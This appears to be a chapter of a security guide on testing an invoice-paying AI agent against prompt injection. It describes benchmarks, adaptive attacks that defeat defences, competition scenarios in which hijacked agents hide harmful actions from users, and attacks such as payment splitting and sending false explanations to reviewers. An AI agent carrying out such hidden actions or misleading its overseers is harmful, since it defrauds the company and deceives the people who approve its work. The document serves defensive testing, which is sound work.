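Testers can assess how much harm an agent could do before anyone writes an attack. OpenAI's guide starts with the agent's reachable surface, which is the data, systems and network destinations it can reach and the actions it can take. Testers can then work out the blast radius that remains under the enforced controls, followed by the maximum completed effect, which is the worst result the agent can bring about without a further independent decision. Instructions in the system prompt change none of these, because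 nothing enforces them.

For the invoice agent on Monday's run, the inventory might look like this:

| What the agent can reach | Harm that remains possible | Independent decision that could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice mailbox | Suppliers' bank details go to the model service | None |
| Purchase orders in the task | Prices go to the model service | None |
| Payment system | Unjustified payments to registered suppliers | Clerk's approval, above €10,000 |
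| Query agent | A supplier receives a misleading answer | None |
| Sandbox for scripts | Damaged temporary files and wasted computing time | None, but the run stops after 20 minutes |

The policy allows 15 payments an hour of up to €10,000 each but sets no limit on the total, so the result in the payment row depends on how long the agent can continue. The table assumes that someone checks the payments at the end of an eight-hour day and that only a clerk can start a new run.

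| Controls in force | Most the agent can pay before a person decides |
|---|---|
| Limits on the size and hourly number of payments | €1,200,000 |
| The same, plus a 20-minute limit on each run | €150,000 |
| The same, plus a cap on each order of €10,000 or its value, whichever is lower | €18,200 |

The last figure is the sum of €8,200 for PO-2209 and €10,000 towards PO-2214. The calculation also exposed a gap, because the agent could pay that €10,000 before a person had reviewed PO-2214, and the review was supposed to come first. If the payment system blocks unapproved part payments for orders above €10,000, the maximum falls to €8,200.

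All of that money would go to a genuine supplier, so a bad payment would be easier to recover but perhaps harder to notice. OpenAI wants security teams to consider which outcomes would be hard to detect afterwards, and a payment for broken brackets is probably one of them.

Testers should build this inventory by experiment, because the agent's registration lists only the access somebody meant to allow. They can log in with the agent's credentials and try every folder, tool and network address.

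### How an attack benchmark works

Many attack benchmarks follow the design of *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). *AgentDojo* simulates four environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each contains data that the agent can read and change with its tools, and some of the text fields are placeholders where an attack can be inserted. A user task is a legitimate request, such as paying a bill saved in a file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as getting the agent to send as much money as possible to another account.

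The benchmark combines every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The banking environment has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, which makes 144 cases, and the four environments together have 629. In each case, the software inserts the attack into text that the agent has to read, then runs the agent. Ordinary code compares the environment's data before and after the run to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

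Testers need at least these measures:

- **Attack success rate** is the share of attacked cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.
- **Task success under attack** is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- **False refusals** are the legitimate actions that a defence blocks, as a share of all legitimate actions.

AgentDojo reports attack success, task success under attack, and the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. No single measure is enough, because an invoice agent that refuses every payment has an attack success rate of zero but never pays an invoice. AgentDojo does not separately measure false refusals, which are one reason an agent may complete fewer tasks with a defence on.

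In 2024, agents completed fewer than 66% of AgentDojo's tasks without any attack, and attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best agents. Newer benchmarks are harder. AgentDyn adds 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases, according to *PI-Hunter* (2026). *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn's tasks as longer and says they include helpful instructions from third parties. An agent therefore can't do well by ignoring everything that looks like an instruction. The invoice agent has the same problem, since a supplier may legitimately ask it to quote an invoice number with the payment.

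*AutoDojo*, by Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), builds on both benchmarks and generates new attacks for each defence. They tested ten defences on five models and found that many either allowed attacks or greatly reduced the agent's usefulness. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the content the agent read determine the action, as in "deal with whatever the suppliers are asking for", than when the user named the action and left only the details open, as in "pay last week's invoices".

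TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks through chat, while attacks hidden in content that an agent processed succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. The second rate is the relevant one for an agent that reads invoices.

These benchmarks leave out much of the architecture. AgentDojo's tools change simulated data directly, so there is no payment token to steal and no authorization server to revoke one. Ma and colleagues assume that nobody tampers with the agent's runtime or its defences. Chu found no benchmark in his survey that tests attacks across sessions, such as a false note that an agent saves one week and uses the next. Chains of agents also need their own tests, because an agent with a perfect AgentDojo score might still accept a forged instruction from another agent.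 Peters-Gill and colleagues discovered boundary laundering in one such test.

### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

A fixed attack set tests every defence with the same malicious text. A developer can tune a classifier to recognise that text, often by its wording, without making it recognise malicious requests in general. An attacker can then evade the classifier by rewording the request.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how much more often attacks can succeed when they are adapted to the defence. It tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the defences, spotlighting and repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Adapted attacks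 succeeded more than 95% of the time against the same two.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had found a similar effect earlier when it worked with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reported in January 2025 that the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one 81%. The team developed its attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and measured them on others, so the higher figure doesn't come from fitting an attack to one request. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

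Attackers can adapt an attack without inside knowledge. In AutoDojo, a language model acts as the attacker and is given only the success rate of each malicious text. It keeps a ranked list of its attempts, analyzes why some worked better than others, writes a new one and adds the result to the list. Real attackers can get the same information. For example, a fraudster can easily count the payments that arrive, though not the invoices that failed.

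This method raised the attack success rate against PIGuard, a classifier for planted instructions, from zero to 28% on GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, but the comparison between defences is still informative. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on this model, but only Progent, which limits tool calls with rules outside the model, also withstood the adapted attacks.

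Fixed sets remain useful for checking that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness. But readers of safety reports should check which kind of test produced a number. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google report results from replaying a fixed set of attacks from a public competition. VentureBeat compared how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta reported such tests for their models in 2026, and only Anthropic showed how attack success increases with repeated attempts.

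Nasr and colleagues broke defences ranging from extra prompts to special training of the model. Their result is therefore little evidence about a payment limit, which no wording can change. To test that limit adaptively, a tester would look for ways around it, such as splitting a payment or adding payments to a batch after approval.

### What public competitions have found

Competitions bring in people who are good at finding new attacks. Gray Swan ran two large ones with UK AISI and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier one, which took place over a month in spring 2025 and, according to Gray Swan (2025), awarded $171,800 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse the later one in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

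| | 2025 challenge | Later competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Target behaviours or scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes as a share of attempts | About 3.4% | 3.2% |

In the later competition, each participant saw a conversation between a user and an agent, and controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email. The attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, keep the user from noticing. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Software checked the agent's actions, and a language model judged whether the agent's answer hid them.

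Every model failed at least once. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors. Despite the low rate for Opus 4.5, participants found a successful attack on it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A company should therefore include attacks developed against strong models in its tests, even if it uses a weaker one.

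The rates depend heavily on what the researchers count. Participants could try an attack and see the response before submitting the attack for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2%, but dividing by the 67,634 submissions would give 12.8%. The paper on the 2025 challenge reports an overall rate of 12.7%, which can't be a share of all 1.8 million attempts. On that paper's measure, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%.

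Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants knew the conversation and the exact action they had to cause. The rates also apply only to the models, since a harmful call counted as a success even where a payment system with its own limits might have refused it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such competitions particularly for models that already resist known fixed attacks.

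### The statistics of repeated attempts

If each attack succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a $p = 0.1\%$ chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63%. A fraudster who sends 20 emails a week would make 1,000 attempts in 50 weeks.

Testers have often seen no successes and want to know how large $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, could still be. After $n$ trials without a success, the upper limit at 95% confidence solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and is roughly $3/n$. After 300 trials without a success, $p$ could still be about 1%. At that rate, a fraudster who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 trials without a success.

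Both calculations can mislead because attempts are often not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives measured rates for strong attacks on that model. The table compares these rates with the formula's results.

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

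The formula overestimates the danger here, probably because no attempt succeeds in some scenarios, as with Opus 4.6. If half of all scenarios are immune and an attack succeeds 2% of the time in the others, the average is 1%. The formula then predicts a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts, but the true figure is 43% because repeated attempts don't help in immune scenarios. CAISI saw the same pattern when it repeated five attacks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, but it would have risen to nearly 100% if each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success.

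The formula can also underestimate the danger, because attackers learn. In the later competition, successes against several models rose faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants had discovered a strategy they could reuse. A success rate measured on the first day of such a test would be lower than the rate in the second week.

Attackers can also learn after a test in which every attack fails, and this is the main weakness of such a test. Willison (2026) warned that 6,000 failed prompt injection attempts give no guarantee against a more sophisticated approach. With 6,000 failures, the formula would put $p$ below about 0.05%, but only for further attempts of the same kind.

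Testers learn more about a fixed rule by sending 300 different requests, especially ones near a limit, than by sending the same request 300 times. If the enforcement point refuses a payment to an unknown account once, it should refuse the identical request every time, so repeating the test adds almost nothing.

### A test plan for the invoice agent

None of these benchmarks covers the manufacturer's whole architecture, so the manufacturer needs its own tests, run on a copy of the system with invented suppliers and a simulated bank. In every run, the testers record what the model proposed, which control, if any, blocked it, and what the simulated bank paid. They also record how many legitimate invoices the agent completed and how long these took.

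| Test | What the testers do | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work | Process 300 legitimate invoices, including unusual ones | The agent pays them with few false refusals |
| Hijacked model | Replace the model with a script that requests harmful actions | Losses stay within the calculated maximum |
| Missing layer | Switch off one layer and repeat the attacks | Another layer prevents the loss |
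| Stolen token | Use a copied token from another machine | The payment system refuses it |
| False attestation | Present outdated or unsuitable reports | The key management service withholds its keys |
| Revocation | Withdraw the agent's authority during a run | Every service stops accepting it within a set time |

The hijacked-model test matters most for payments. Tran and colleagues argue that enforcement has to constrain an agent even after an attacker has compromised its reasoning. A script can test this without prompt injection by requesting the largest possible payments, splitting them, sending several at once, trying tools not mentioned in any rule and attempting to reach the payment system directly. If it gets more than €18,200 out of the simulated bank, either the calculation or a control is wrong. The results remain valid when the model provider releases a new version, unlike those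 of tests that depend on the model's behaviour.

The script should also send the clerk false explanations, because an attacker who controls the model controls its answers. Only a test with real reviewers can show whether such messages get a bad payment approved. Human testers should also attack the real model, with full knowledge of the policy and several weeks to work. They can follow CAISI by developing attacks on one set of invoices and measuring them on another, which avoids fitting the attacks to particular invoices.

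Switching off layers shows which ones back each other up. If the tool-call check is off and a planted instruction tells the agent to edit the supplier register, the limits in the agent's token should still stop the edit. If the edit goes through, the company has been relying on the tool-call check alone. If switching off a layer never changes the result, that layer may be useless, or the attacks may not include the adversary it protects against. For example, moving the agent out of its trusted execution environment (TEE) will make no difference to attacks by email. To test that layer, testers also have to act as the cloud operator and try to read the machine's memory or edit the policy.

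Seven layers require seven tests with one layer removed and 21 with two removed. The pairs are worth testing for high-stakes actions because they can reveal dependent failures that make several layers weaker than they appear. Recording usefulness and delay in the same runs shows how much each layer affects them. If a layer stops no attack that the others miss and blocks 2% of legitimate invoices, the clerk has six extra invoices to handle each week with no gain in security.

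To test the defenses against stolen tokens, the testers copy a token from Monday's run and send it from another computer without the matching private key. The payment system should refuse it. It should also refuse a signed proof that it has already seen, and any token that has expired or names another server as its audience. Then the testers should use the token together with its key, as an intruder inside the agent's environment could. The payment system will accept it, so this tests whether restricting payments by purchase order and amount limits the damage. OpenAI's list of failures to test covers replay protection and delegation, so the testers should repeat these tests with the sub-agent's token.

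Testers can check how the system handles false attestation without breaking any hardware. They can replay yesterday's report, present a report from a retired version with a known flaw, or start a genuine TEE with the wrong program inside. Forough and colleagues note that attestation is only as useful as the verifier's ability to interpret both the platform and the identity of the code. A service that checks only the manufacturer's signature would accept the wrong program. To imitate physical attacks that steal a signing key, testers can make the test service trust their own key, sign a false report that looks valid, and see whether the list of approved machines stops it.

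A revocation test measures how long each service keeps accepting a revoked token. While the agent works, a test program uses the agent's token to make a harmless request to each service every second. Someone revokes the token at 9:31:00, and the testers note the last request that each service accepts. A service that checks only the signature and expiry time may accept the token until it expires at 9:35. The testers repeat this with the sub-agent's token and with a payment already waiting in a queue. OpenAI recommends confirming that previously granted access and delegated work have stopped, but gives no target time. The finance department can set one based on the possible loss. Without a cap on each order, the agent could send 15 payments totalling €150,000 in those four minutes. The caps limit its total payments to €18,200, however long revocation takes.

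OpenAI also recommends response drills before a company gives an agent broad autonomy, including one with a compromised tool and one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data. The drills measure how long people take to notice the problem and decide to revoke the token, which may be much longer than the four minutes.

### What formal proofs can and cannot cover

A test covers the attacks that someone tried. A formal proof can cover every possible attack within stated assumptions, which is also how cryptographers usually define security, as Nasr and colleagues explain. For the invoice agent, the cap on each purchase order is a good subject for a proof. Let $s$ be the total that the agent has already paid for an order and $L$ the most it may pay without approval. The payment system accepts a new payment of amount $a$ only if

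$$a > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad s+a \le L,$$

and then adds $a$ to $s$. The total starts at zero, which is within the limit, and no accepted payment can take it above $L$. The total therefore stays within the limit after any number of payments, whatever the model reads or proposes. No number of failed attacks could establish that.

But the proof describes a simplified system, in which every payment goes through this check and the software handles payments one at a time. If two payments of €6,000 arrive together, both checks may read a total of zero before either payment adds to it. The supplier then receives €12,000 despite a limit of €10,000. The proof also assumes that $L$ is right, and it doesn't cover whether the brackets arrived intact.

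Proofs of larger parts have similar limits. RANDORI's proofs depend on correct initial labels. The proof of Omega's attestation protocol depends on sound hardware reports, which a physical attack on a TEE can invalidate.

Proofs also need a precise specification of what the agent should do. Ma and colleagues observe the same of defences that constrain an agent's actions. The cap has such a specification, but a request to deal with whatever the suppliers are asking for is too vague to prove much about beyond general limits on money and data.

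When the manufacturer has proved a rule, testers can concentrate on the proof's assumptions. They can send two €6,000 payments at the same instant, send two more with a restart of the payment system in between, and check whether any other program can bypass the cap when paying the supplier.
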